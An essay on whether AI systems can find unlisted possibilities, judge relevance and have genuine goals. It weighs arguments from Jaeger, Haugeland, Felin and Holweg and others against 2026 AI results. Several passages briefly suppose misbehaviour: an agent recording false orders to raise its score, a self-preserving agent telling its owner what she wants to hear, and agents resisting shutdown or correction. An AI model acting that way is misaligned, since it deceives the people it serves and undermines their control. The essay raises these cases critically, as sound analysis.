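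Roli and colleagues also consider a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block. It could bump into the block at random and register that it is hard and sharp. But it would have no way to tell that this property matters and the block's moving to the left does not, or that it is getting closer to its goal. If success takes five steps with ten options each, a robot with no sign of progress may need 100,000 attempts, while one that can tell after each step whether it chose correctly needs at most 50. A robot that has already learned how other things break can treat a dent or a crack as a sign of progress. A person who had never seen anything break would have the same difficulty as the robot with the engine block.

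If fixed low-level rules implied fixed concepts, the argument would seem to rule out brains as well, because neurons follow the laws of chemistry and physics, which do not change when someone has an idea. Roli and colleagues reply that organisms are not Turing machines, since they continually rebuild themselves. But in this argument they infer that organisms are not Turing machines from the premise that organisms find new uses and algorithms cannot. Using that conclusion to defend the premise would be circular, so the conclusion needs independent support from biology.

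Another of their replies is a problem for their conclusion. They take seriously the objection that nobody may be able to tell a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent by observation, and they answer that their account explains more about living things. Perhaps it does, but a program that nobody could tell from an improvising person would find new uses for engine blocks, and their argument was supposed to show that no program can.

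### Mathematical insight

Roli and colleagues extend their claim to mathematics because it is among the most rule-bound human activities. They cite Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's last theorem to stumbling about in a dark room until he found the light switch, then moving on to the next dark room. They say each switch is an insight, and "the insight itself is not algorithmic".

Mathematical results from 2026 are strong evidence that a program can find possibilities nobody listed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. The analysis also found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.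 Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

One counterexample is especially relevant here because finding it meant constructing something new. When a ball rotates, most directions change, but the axis stays where it is. The invariant subspace problem asks whether something similar always happens in a Hilbert space, a kind of space that can have infinitely many dimensions. Specifically, must every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space map some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the zero subspace? *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that proves the answer is no by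 constructing an operator with no such subspace. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and proof-checking programs have accepted a formal version.

Nobody had listed that operator, and the model could not have found it by trying every possibility. Even a proof of 1,000 characters, drawn from 50 symbols, is one of about 10 to the power of 1,699 possible strings. The system had to select promising ideas from a space too large to search exhaustively, which is what Wiles's light switches were supposed to illustrate. Either an algorithm has had insights or such problems can be solved without them, so an appeal to insight no longer shows that algorithms cannot solve them.

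A defender can reply that mathematics is a formal world after all. Its axioms and definitions fix what follows from them, so the operator was implicit in the definition of a Hilbert space before anyone looked for it, whereas an engine block has no axioms. This is a reasonable position, but a defender who takes it gives up the claim about mathematical insight and has only the physical cases left to support the argument. The reply does point to a difference that matters to the founder. People had posed the invariant subspace problem decades earlier, and a program could check the answer, whereas nobody has posed the founder's question for her and she has nothing to check her answer with. The AI proofs are therefore strong evidence that a program can find something nobody listed, but much weaker evidence that it can notice which question to ask.

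### From the frame problem to the relevance problem

A program that can generate 100 billion possible uses still has to pick out the few worth trying. A person reading one per second would need more than 3,000 years to read them all.

AI researchers first met this difficulty in a narrower form, the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. It arises for programs that use logic to reason about actions. If such a program raises the price of the founder's device, it cannot conclude that the device is still white unless it has a rule that changing a price does not change a colour. With 50 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might have to write nearly 50,000 rules about what does not change. Logicians later dealt with much of this problem by letting programs assume that a fact stays true unless a rule specifies that an action changes it.

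Philosophers saw a broader problem behind it. In a 1984 story by Daniel Dennett, a robot must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon that the battery is on, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off just as this robot finishes proving that removing the wagon would not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant side effects from irrelevant ones, but it is still outside the room, identifying thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore, when the bomb explodes.

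*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) calls this the problem of relevance and argues that every organism solves it, from bacteria upwards, but that no algorithm can. What is relevant depends on the creature as well as the surroundings. A porpoise and a single-celled paramecium both swim in water, but the paramecium is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through.

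They give several reasons why no algorithm could do this in general. The features that might matter in a situation cannot be written down as a definite set. Relevant features also have nothing in common across situations, just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment. Finally, a program needs a limited set of things to search for a solution, but choosing that set is another search problem, which needs a limited set of its own, and so on. Rules of thumb do not help, because a program would have to recognise what kind of situation it is in before it could pick the right rule.

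The lack of a common feature is less of an obstacle than it looks, since networks learn to recognise chairs even though photographs of chairs have no single feature in common either. The regress is more serious, but like the regress about applying rules, it stops only a system that has to settle each question by an explicit procedure before starting on the next. A system can also be built so that some things simply influence it more than others.

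Present language models work roughly like this. A mechanism called attention gives every earlier piece of the text a score, which depends on numbers learned in training, and turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into weights that add up to 1:

weight of item i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

Suppose a model is working out why the founder's sales are slow, and three notes in her file score 4, 1 and 0. Their weights are then about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the first note dominates what the model does next. The model does not have to decide beforehand which notes to consider, so the regress does not begin. Real models repeat this step many times with different scores.

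This does not solve the whole problem, because attention weighs only what is already in the model's input, and scores learned from ordinary businesses may be wrong for an unusual one. But these limits affect how well a system picks out what matters, and people have similar ones. The founder, for example, cannot notice that the hospital orders are important if nobody shows her the order book.

A blog review of the article, also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization*, offers a different computational reply. It argues that Jaeger and colleagues think of computation too narrowly, as one machine following instructions in sequence, and that networks of machines exchanging messages could avoid the regress. It then concludes that life is "hypercomputational", meaning that it can do things no Turing machine can. This concedes that ordinary algorithms can't solve the relevance problem, which seems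 unnecessary. A single Turing machine can imitate a finite network of Turing machines by carrying out their steps in turn, so if such a network could solve the problem, an ordinary algorithm could too.

Jaeger and colleagues allow that a program can mimic the way organisms find what is relevant, though never completely, and they warn against confusing a simulation with the real thing. The warning is fair for a storm, since simulated rain doesn't wet the ground. But a simulated chess player makes real moves, and if a simulated inventor designed a better casing for the founder's device, a factory could produce it. A good enough imitation is therefore sufficient for finding new possibilities.

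### Theories ahead of the data

Good scientists can also misjudge what is relevant. In 1888 Joseph LeConte set out to show that people would never build a flying machine. He compared species of birds by weight, found none above 50 pounds that could fly, and noted that the heaviest flyers had trouble getting off the ground. He treated weight as the relevant factor. Felin and Holweg use this case in *Theory Is All You Need* to argue that people think in a way that AI does not.

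Felin and Holweg argue that an AI system keeps its beliefs in proportion to its data, while people can also hold a belief that the data do not yet support and use it to choose experiments that produce new data. They call this a data-belief asymmetry. For example, around 1900 the evidence against powered flight looked strong. Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists of the time, had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in it. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died after a crash in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Wilbur Wright described his belief in flight as an affliction. But that belief led the brothers to divide the task into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, and so work out what to measure.

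Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained on everything published by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. They think the model would have repeated the majority view and described Galileo as deluded, since most of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe. It would have had no way to distinguish Galileo's true but unpopular belief from the astronomer Tycho Brahe's false belief in astrology.

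They are right that updating on evidence does not produce hypotheses or show which evidence to collect. Karni and Vierø's rule does neither, since it rescales the founder's probabilities only after somebody has mentioned the rival. It does not follow that people do these things by believing more than the evidence supports, or that machines cannot do them.

An agent can test an idea without believing it. Suppose a new wing shape has only a 2 per cent chance of working, success would be worth 1,000 and the test costs 5. The expected gain is 0.02 × 1,000 − 5 = 15, so an agent who thinks the idea will probably fail should still test it. The Wrights may have needed their conviction to persist through years of disappointment, but a program does not get discouraged in that way. The evidence was also less one-sided than the experts thought. Lilienthal made many successful glides before his death,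 engines were getting lighter, and LeConte's figures concerned animals that fly by muscle power.

Training on text does not force a system to repeat the majority view. The model of 1633 could have learned Copernicus's arguments as well as Ptolemy's, and its developers could have rewarded it for accurate predictions instead of agreement. Johannes Kepler, who put the sun at the centre, had already published tables that predicted Mercury's passage across the sun in 1631 far better than older tables did, so rewarding accuracy would have tended to favour his system. The model could not have looked at the sky, but Galileo also needed a telescope to see the moons of Jupiter, so a fair comparison of their reasoning would have to give both the same observations.

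Felin and Holweg also wrote that a language model cannot solve new problems and only repeats the words that go with reasoning. The proofs of 2026 refute that, and AI systems have since done well even on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the puzzle test that Felin and Holweg cite. Felin and Holweg acknowledged in a footnote that future systems might replicate the kinds of thinking they consider unique to people. Their claim is therefore about the systems of their time, unlike the argument from unlistable uses.

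They also admit that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or ahead of its time. Many inventors were as sure as the Wrights but never flew. The brothers differed in how they responded to failure. When their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables, they built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 small wings and replaced the tables with their own. They corrected their scheme because the world did not fit it, which is close to what Smith means by judgement.

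### Four problems for a new business

Unlike the air the Wrights studied, markets change when people form beliefs about them. Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?*, argue that AI will help entrepreneurs only as far as it can deal with four connected problems of Knightian uncertainty. The table applies each problem to the founder.

| Problem | How it affects the founder | How far a machine might help |
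|---|---|---|
| Actor ignorance | She does not know what hospitals need, or which options she has overlooked | It can read far more than she can, but not what nobody has recorded |
| Practical indeterminism | Adoption depends on so many interacting events that present facts do not settle it | It can simulate many possible futures, but small errors may grow |
| Agentic novelty | Somebody may invent a product that makes hers useless | It can propose inventions of its own, but cannot foresee everyone else's |
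| Competitive recursion | Rivals act on what they expect her to do, and she acts on what she expects of them | It can model her rivals, who may be using the same model |

The last problem could get worse as AI improves. If the founder and a rival ask the same program for a market with no sellers, and it suggests hospitals to both, that market will soon have two sellers.

Townsend and colleagues conclude that these problems involve computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it or simulate every step. If a market is like this, even a faster computer may not be able to predict where it will be in five years. But irreducibility limits people's predictions too, so it gives no reason to think that the founder would judge better than a machine.

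An earlier study of Knight's writings supports part of their case. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, find that Knight's idea of uncertainty combined indeterminism in the world with the decision-maker's partial knowledge and subjective beliefs. If this view is right, more data and computing power can reduce the founder's ignorance, but some uncertainty will remain because the future is not yet settled.

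Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) replied to Townsend and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, arguing that the idea of uncertainty itself needs to change. Stratos Ramoglou also argued, with Yanto Chandra and Qian Jin in *Opportunity or Machine Hallucination?* (Journal of Management Studies), that AI increases uncertainty by making new business ideas plentiful. An entrepreneur can be certain that an idea was a real opportunity only after it has succeeded, and most of the ideas a machine produces are not opportunities. In one of their examples, an AI system reports a gap in the market for a health supplement. The data look convincing, and an entrepreneur spends her savings and a year of work before she learns that the gap never existed.

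Suppose one idea in 1,000 is a real opportunity, and the founder's checks pass 90 per cent of the real ones and 5 per cent of the others. If a machine gives her 10,000 ideas, her checks will pass 9 of the 10 real opportunities and about 500 of the other ideas. Fewer than 2 per cent of the ideas that pass are worth pursuing, so she would gain more from better checks than from more ideas.

Ramoglou, Chandra and Jin therefore recommend that entrepreneurs use AI to widen the range of ideas and then focus on eliminating the bad ones, using rules of thumb suited to their circumstances. They think people should lead the elimination because people have a more realistic sense of what is possible. This nearly reverses the view of Roli and colleagues, who thought machines could not come up with anything new. The recommendation fits the example of the 100 billion phrases, where generating uses was easy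 and choosing among them was hard. But the claim that people choose better is a conjecture, and the supplement example does not support it, since a person decided to spend the money.

### The argument from complexity

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach the same conclusion as Roli and colleagues without relying on lists of uses. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and body together. To give a machine this capacity, engineers would need a mathematical model of the system that a computer could run. Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can build an adequate model, because complex systems keep changing how they behave and depend on their surroundings and their past in ways that no set of equations captures. The weather is also a complex system, and it is so hard to model that forecasts lose their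 accuracy after a week or two.

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport replied in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that Landgrebe and Smith's argument shows at most a practical impossibility, given current mathematics, rather than a logical one like the impossibility of an algorithm that decides every formula of first-order logic. They have not shown that no other kind of theory could succeed, and Rapaport adds that a perfect model may not be necessary.

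His last point seems the most damaging, because the argument assumes that engineers must model human intelligence to build a machine that can do the same things. Developers built the systems that solved open problems in 2026 without modelling a mathematician's brain, just as the Wrights flew without a complete theory of birds.

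## Whether something must be at stake for the system

If the founder's business fails, she loses her savings and perhaps her home, while an AI agent that ran it for her would lose nothing. Programs have found things that nobody had listed, so wanting does not seem necessary for that. Roli and colleagues had thought that algorithms cannot find new uses for objects because they cannot want anything. Someone can accept that programs make such discoveries and still hold that they neither act nor judge, because nothing matters to them. One version of this claim comes from biology and starts with the needs of living things, and another comes from philosophy and starts with what it takes to be right or wrong about the world.

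### How a cell maintains itself

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, bases the biological version on the way organisms produce themselves. Consider a single cell in a pond. Its parts keep breaking down, so it has to keep making new ones, and three processes make this possible:

- **Synthesis.** Enzymes, which are proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions, turn nutrients into new proteins and into material for the membrane around the cell.
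- **A stable interior.** A new protein is a long chain that works only after it folds into the right shape, and it folds properly only if conditions inside the cell are right.
- **Transport.** Proteins in the membrane keep the interior stable by letting nutrients in and waste out.

Each process depends on the others. The transport proteins, for example, are products of synthesis and had to fold before they could work.

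An enzyme or a membrane is a constraint, meaning that it channels physical and chemical processes in some directions and not others. In a cell, each constraint helps produce at least one other and depends on at least one other for its own production. Biologists call this closure of constraints. The cell is closed only in this sense, since it needs a constant supply of food and energy from outside. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, but it does not make its wick. A robot vacuum cleaner can return to its charger, but it cannot make or replace its motor.

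In Jaeger's view, this is where goals come from. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison because it would otherwise stop existing, and nobody told it to. He does not think this takes any cognition or intention. In the interview Brain Inspired's *Agency and the Cyborg Myth* (2026), he applied the idea to judgement and said of computers that "nothing is good or bad for them". The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

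1. An organism has to keep producing its own parts, or it stops existing.
2. It therefore has needs, and things can be good or bad for it.
3. These needs give it a goal that nobody assigned, which is to stay alive.
4. This goal makes some facts relevant to it and others irrelevant.
5. An algorithm does not have to do anything to persist, and people supply its goals.
6. Nothing is therefore good or bad for an algorithm, or relevant to it.
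7. Only something for which things can be good or bad can act or judge.
8. An algorithm can therefore neither act nor judge.

### Testing the biological argument

The first two steps identify a real difference. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) point out in *A Matter of Time* that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, but the standards for that behaviour have different origins. A person decides what temperature the thermostat should keep, while the cell's own organisation determines what the cell needs.

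Organisms do not always aim to stay alive, though. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. Jaeger treats such sacrifices as exceptions and explains most of them by the benefit to offspring or relatives. But then the salmon's goal comes from natural selection, which shaped the behaviour of salmon long before the individual fish hatched, rather than from the fish's need to maintain itself.

Step 5 is true of a program in storage, which people can copy, erase and reload without affecting how it performs, but it is less clearly true of a running program. Suppose the founder's agent must pay for its own computing from what it earns, and she has arranged to delete it if the money runs out. The agent then has to do something to persist. Jaeger could correctly reply that it still doesn't make its own parts, but he would then have to explain why making one's parts creates a stake and paying for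 them does not.

The argument depends mostly on step 7. An accountant who examines the founder's books can see that the hospital orders are relevant to the question of why kitchen sales are slow. They are relevant because of the question, not because of anything the accountant needs. Similarly, a judge who is terminally ill and no longer cares whether she lives another week can still tell a relevant precedent from an irrelevant one. Jaeger remarks in a footnote on suicide that it takes considerable effort to overcome the survival instinct, but overcoming it does not make a person lose her judgement.

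A defender can answer that the judge's cells maintain themselves whatever she cares about. But they would also do so if she were in a coma, so the defender still needs to show what their activity contributes to her reading of a precedent. Judgement may well have first arisen in creatures with needs, but that would not show that everything capable of judgement must have needs.

Having needs is not enough for judgement either. The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that resemble its food but that it cannot use. Like the sponge larva, it cannot consider whether its receptors are misleading it. Jaeger says that even a bacterium can pick out what is good for it, but this ability is much simpler than judgement. López-Díaz and Gershenson are also more cautious about agency. Among systems that maintain themselves, they count as agents only those that adjust their interactions with the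 environment in anticipation of possible futures.

### Having a goal and being assigned one

Jaeger writes that an algorithm's goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside", and that it therefore either acts on behalf of a person or does not act at all. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) separates two questions that Jaeger conflates: whether a system evaluates its own behaviour, and where its standard of success comes from.

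| System | How it evaluates its own behaviour | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labelled pictures | It does not | People's labels |
| Planning program | Checks whether it has reached the goal | People's description of the goal |
| Thermostat | Measures how far it is from the target at each moment | The setting people choose |
| Reinforcement learning agent | Assesses what its actions led to over time | People's choice of reward |
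| Organism | Does better or worse at staying alive | Its own need to maintain itself |

Rafiee and Sutton group language models with the classifier because they learn by imitating human text. That description no longer fits models that developers also train by reward, which belong closer to the fourth row. Even in that row, people set the standard, and Rafiee and Sutton conclude that no AI system yet has the full autonomy of an organism. Some programs generate their own reward when they learn something new, but a programmer decided that learning should be rewarded.

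One objection is that people's goals come from outside too. The founder did not choose to need food or to love her children, and her parents taught her honesty with praise and punishment. If goals that came from outside did not count as her own, she would have hardly any.

A designer's purposes do not seem to affect whether something is at stake for a system. A defender can reply that a company builds an AI agent to serve the company's purposes, while evolution has no purposes for the organisms it produces. But suppose a biologist assembled a cell from chemicals to clean up oil spills, and it was identical to a natural bacterium that digests oil. The cell would have the same needs as the bacterium, despite the biologist's plans for it. Jaeger should agree, since he predicts that any artificial general intelligence will come out of a biological laboratory.

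The better reply is that a system can be assigned a goal without having it. An employee ordered to sell the device to hospitals may do only what her manager checks. If she comes to care about the sale, she notices opportunities nobody told her to look for, keeps working when the manager is away, and objects if he proposes something that would ruin it. The goal is then hers, even though it came from him, because of how it guides what she notices and does.

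By this standard, AI agents are a mixed case. If the founder replaces "sell to hospitals" with "sell to restaurants" in her agent's instructions, the agent will usually switch without objecting, which suggests that the first goal was only assigned to it. Tendencies that training built into the network's weights, such as a reluctance to lie to customers, may survive a change of instructions. Developers could remove them with further training, but years of pressure can change a person's values too.

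A system can also form its own values to serve a goal it was assigned. Chai and Railton describe AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It developed its own way of evaluating positions and played entirely new moves, and its developers found that it improved as they removed human input. But AlphaZero could not decide that winning was not worth pursuing.

### Caring whether one is right

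The version based on commitment does not depend on biology. The American philosopher John Haugeland is known for remarking that "Computers don't give a damn", which Epoché Magazine (2023) quotes in an article against trusting software with life-and-death decisions. He explained his reasoning in an interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (Haugeland and Pagondiotis, 2006).

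A map is about a city only because people use it that way. Haugeland calls this derivative intentionality, where intentionality means being about something. A person's thoughts about the city do not borrow their meaning from anyone else's use of them, so their intentionality is original. He holds that original intentionality requires a difference between being right and wrong that depends on the things themselves. Together with an addition by Brian Cantwell Smith, this gives the following argument:

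1. To judge is to take a view that the world could show to be wrong.
2. The view is the judge's own only if she holds herself to that standard, and so treats a conflict with the evidence as something she has to resolve.
3. To do this, she must care whether she is right.
4. To care, she must be vulnerable to real threats.
5. Present machines are not vulnerable in this way and do not care.
6. Present machines therefore do not judge.

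Haugeland's example is science. Scientists make claims that experiments could refute, and somebody who did not mind when results conflicted with their claims could not be a scientist. Haugeland distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. The ordinary kind involves working to bring theory and observation into agreement. The deeper kind involves facing the possibility of having to give up the whole theory, as the founder may have to give up the idea that she sells a kitchen device.

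Smith adds the fourth step in Scientific American, where he writes that there must be stakes, "real-world threats to which the system is vulnerable". He also asks why we trust adults and not children to look after a child. A child left in charge might protest after a catastrophe, "But I did everything you said!" An adult who cared about the child they were looking after would have known that no list of instructions covers everything important. The founder could likewise complain about an agent that carried out every order while her customers left.

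Smith describes a real failure, but caring is not the only thing that could prevent it. The founder needs an agent that recognises when her instructions no longer serve their purpose. An inexperienced babysitter may care a great deal and still not see the danger.

Haugeland also argued that people can refuse to follow a rule, while a machine cannot refuse to execute whatever program has the highest priority. He considered the reply that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule of her own, and called it "absurd, and even vile". That phrase expresses his view but doesn't support it. A processor cannot refuse an instruction, just as a neuron cannot refuse to fire, so the person should be compared with the whole system. A language model can decline an order from the founder. Haugeland might answer that its developers trained it to decline such orders,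 but the person's conscience was also shaped by her past.

### The disinterested judge

A stake in the outcome tends to distort a person's view of the evidence rather than improve their judgement, which is why courts exclude judges who own shares in the companies before them. The founder has the same problem. Her savings depend on the device, so she may be the last person to notice that nobody wants it, and an agent with nothing to lose might tell her sooner.

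Haugeland and Smith have a good answer to the objection that having a stake biases judgement. A judge should be disinterested, meaning that she has no stake in who wins, but she should not be uninterested. If she is bored and decides cases by tossing a coin, she is impartial but judges badly. Smith asks for a stake in getting the answer right, and his description of judgement includes deferring to reality.

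This answer saves the third step but weakens the fourth. A judge with a secure post loses nothing if she decides a case wrongly, and may never learn that she did, but she can still care about deciding it correctly. In Haugeland's account of science, the theory is at risk, not the scientist. A judge therefore has to be open to correction, which is different from being vulnerable to harm, and the argument does not show that a machine must be vulnerable to harm to be open to correction.

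Stakes also affect whom we trust and whom we can hold to account. Investors trust the founder more because she has put in her own money, and the threat of a lawsuit discourages her from lying to them. Jaeger says in Brain Inspired that nobody can assign responsibility to an algorithm, so companies keep a person involved merely to take the blame. These are good reasons not to leave some decisions to a program alone, but they concern accountability rather than the ability to judge, since a person who is beyond punishment may still judge well.

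### Machines with something to lose

Even if judgement did require vulnerability, engineers could try to build vulnerable machines. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, object that AI researchers treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking "whose goals?" They propose robots with homeostasis, regulating their own condition as a body regulates its temperature. They draw on work with soft materials, some of which can detect damage or repair themselves. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they reason that a robot that people keep wired, powered and at a comfortable temperature doesn't need to worry about its own preservation, and so doesn't need feelings.

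Programmed needs predate this proposal. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) describes a 1998 system whose "hunger" rose when it lacked resources and whose "pain" rose when it bumped into things. The system also derived "fear" from collisions, and became less sensitive to collisions when it was "hungry".

A simple formula shows how such a need can change what matters to a system. Let the drive be the square of the gap between the ideal level of something and its present level, and let the reward for an action be the amount by which it reduces the drive:

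drive = (ideal level − present level)²

reward = drive before the action − drive after it

Suppose a robot's ideal battery level is 100. Charging from 20 to 30 reduces the drive from 6,400 to 4,900, a reward of 1,500. Charging from 80 to 90 reduces it from 400 to 100, a reward of 300. The same amount of electricity brings five times the reward at the lower battery level, so the charger becomes more relevant as the battery runs down.

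This reproduces part of what Jaeger describes, since a need makes some facts matter more than others. However, a programmer chose the ideal level, and the robot would behave the same way if she renamed "hunger" to "variable 7". *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) asks what distinguishes a robot with a low battery from one that feels bad about its low battery, and the formula does not provide an answer.

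Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, propose that artificial agents should face real danger, whereas in most simulations an agent that "dies" starts again. They call an agent mortal if it can reach a state from which it can never act or recover, and they suggest letting its sensors, motors and decision-making wear out. They expect such agents to learn more general models of the world and, because the agents' futures depend on one another, to care about others.

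One of the experiments they cite counts against the second expectation. In it, two agents each had to keep their internal condition stable to survive. An agent that could observe its partner's condition helped its partner only when the researchers made the partner's needs part of its own drive. Vulnerability alone therefore did not make an agent care for another, and it is even less clear that it would make an agent care about the truth. If the founder's agent survived only as long as she renewed its contract, it would have a reason to tell her what she wanted to hear.

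Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist being shut down or corrected. They reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous, but they offer no evidence for this. Building vulnerability into a machine would therefore carry a definite risk, and it might not improve the machine's judgement.

Existing robots are a long way from Jaeger's standard. According to *Glamour muscles* (2023), robots that could suffer damage had mostly just endured it. Some could change shape or reattach lost parts to recover a movement, but they could not grow new structures or secure the conditions for their own operation. Jaeger thinks that to meet his standard, a machine would have to make its own hardware, and that nobody is close to achieving this. But he accepted in the 2026 interview that a device with a radically different design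 from present computers could one day have a basic form of judgement.

López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise deny that having an internal purpose is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine. The biologist Michael Levin goes further. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* (2026), he places living and non-living systems on one spectrum and argues that only experiments can determine what each can do. Jaeger says his case against present AI is about design and does not rest on experiments. Examining a computer's design can show whether it makes its own parts, but Levin's approach is better suited to determining whether a system without needs can handle an ill-defined problem.

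### Caring and its imitation

Training by reward gives a network tendencies that resemble caring. The founder's agent may pursue a hospital contract for days, return to it after interruptions and describe the deal as important. To find out whether it cares about sales or only produces the appearance of caring, she could look at several things:

- **When the score and the goal come apart.** If the agent's score depends on recorded orders, it could raise the score by recording false ones. An agent that cared about sales would not do this, even if nobody would find out.
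- **When nobody is checking.** It would work as carefully on tasks that will never affect its score.
- **When it has made a mistake.** It would go back and correct an error that no one else had noticed.
- **When the goal has a cost.** It would give up something else it pursues in order to protect the sale.

No single result would be conclusive, because developers may have trained the agent on similar cases. People can also fake concern, sometimes for years. We usually decide whether someone cares by watching her in many circumstances, especially ones she could not have prepared for. The founder can do the same with a program.

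Failing these tests would be strong evidence that the agent does not care about the goal it was assigned, though it might care about something else, such as the score. Passing them in enough varied situations would show that the agent does care about the goal, if caring about something means having a stable tendency to protect it, notice threats to it and correct mistakes about it. If caring has to involve feeling, the same agent might only resemble one that cares, and these tests could not settle whether it does.

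### Which versions need consciousness

Jaeger's argument does not require consciousness, since it counts a bacterium as an agent without any thought or awareness. Its supporters cannot use a machine's lack of feelings as evidence against its agency unless they apply the same test to bacteria.

Haugeland argues that a judge must commit herself to a standard and may have to give up her whole way of seeing things. He describes what she does and takes responsibility for, not how it feels, so this does not clearly require consciousness. When Smith says that a system must "care", he could mean that it responds to the world in a certain way or that it has a feeling. His argument is much harder to test if he means a feeling.

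Man and Damasio distinguish homeostasis from feeling. A system can regulate its condition without any mental life, while in creatures with minds, feelings express the state of the body. They hope that machines could have "equivalents to feeling" and that building them would help researchers study consciousness, so their proposal leaves questions about consciousness open.

One argument against machine agency depends on self-awareness, not survival. As *Machine Intentions* reconstructs it, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that an original agent must be able to form intentions, that forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective, and that machines necessarily lack one. Suppose the founder reads that "employee 7" is overspending and only later realises that she is employee 7. She already knew the facts about that employee, but she could not intend to cut her own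 spending until she realised they were about her. A program can also connect a record about employee 7 to its own spending and cut back. Baker would have to say that the program still lacks something, but her premise that machines necessarily lack a first-person perspective assumes this, and it is the point that most needs support.

Someone who thinks judgement requires consciousness can accept any finding about what AI systems do and still deny that they exercise judgement. That position is consistent, but it gives the founder no reason to expect a system without consciousness to make worse decisions.

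## How AI systems act in situations they were not told about

Tests can help show whether a system without needs or feelings makes worse decisions in an unfamiliar situation. No test is a large world in the full sense, because its designer has to fix some things in advance. But some tests leave out the rules, the goal or the probabilities, so researchers can see how AI systems act without them.

### Games whose rules change

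AI researchers have long used games as tests because a program's results are easy to score. Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) argued in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* that the usual games had stopped revealing much about general intelligence. Game-playing programs dealt with only two kinds of uncertainty: chance, as in the roll of dice, and ignorance of how good each move was, which enough practice removes. Neither prepares a program for a change in the game itself. If the rook started to move like a bishop halfway through a game of chess, what a trained program had learned about the value of positions would no longer hold, and at best it would need extensive retraining.

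Samothrakis and colleagues define a game of Knightian uncertainty as one where the effects of moves, the rewards, and the possible actions and observations can change abruptly at any point. The player doesn't know which game it is playing, or even which games are possible. This is unawareness, which differs from the ambiguity that mostly concerned Knight.

The proposed tests are milder than the definition. In the "near" test, a program trained on ordinary chess would play variants with, for example, a shuffled starting position or a different board size. In the "far" test, it would play poker or backgammon. In both, the program would first see perhaps five to ten demonstration games, which would show that the game had changed. A player surprised by the rook would have no such warning. The far test is also poorly suited to language models because their training data includes the rules of poker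 and backgammon, so testing them for unawareness requires games that nobody has written about.

### What ARC-AGI-3 leaves out

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC puzzle tests, set up a small game studio. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, describes 135 of the studio's games, 110 of which the foundation keeps private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell, so it has at most 4,102 possible moves at each turn. Nothing changes until it moves. A model learns from the instructions only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to submit a move. It has to work out what the keys do, what the coloured cells represent and what counts as winning.

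In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues compare a player of the ARC-AGI-3 games to a physicist, who must decide which parts of an observation are objects before looking for laws that describe them. Smith calls this registering the world. The games' designers tried to ensure that doing this takes little prior knowledge. A player needs to know that objects persist, that they can fall and bounce, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go".

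Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The Foundation's claim that people can solve all the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

A system gets no credit for levels it does not finish. For each level it finishes, its score is

level score = (actions a typical successful person needed ÷ actions the system needed)²

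with a limit on the credit for beating people. If people needed 10 actions and the system needed 20, it scores 25 per cent, and if it needed 100, it scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, because they combine what the player should have learned earlier. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. An overall score of 70 per cent therefore does not mean that a system solved 70 per cent of the games.

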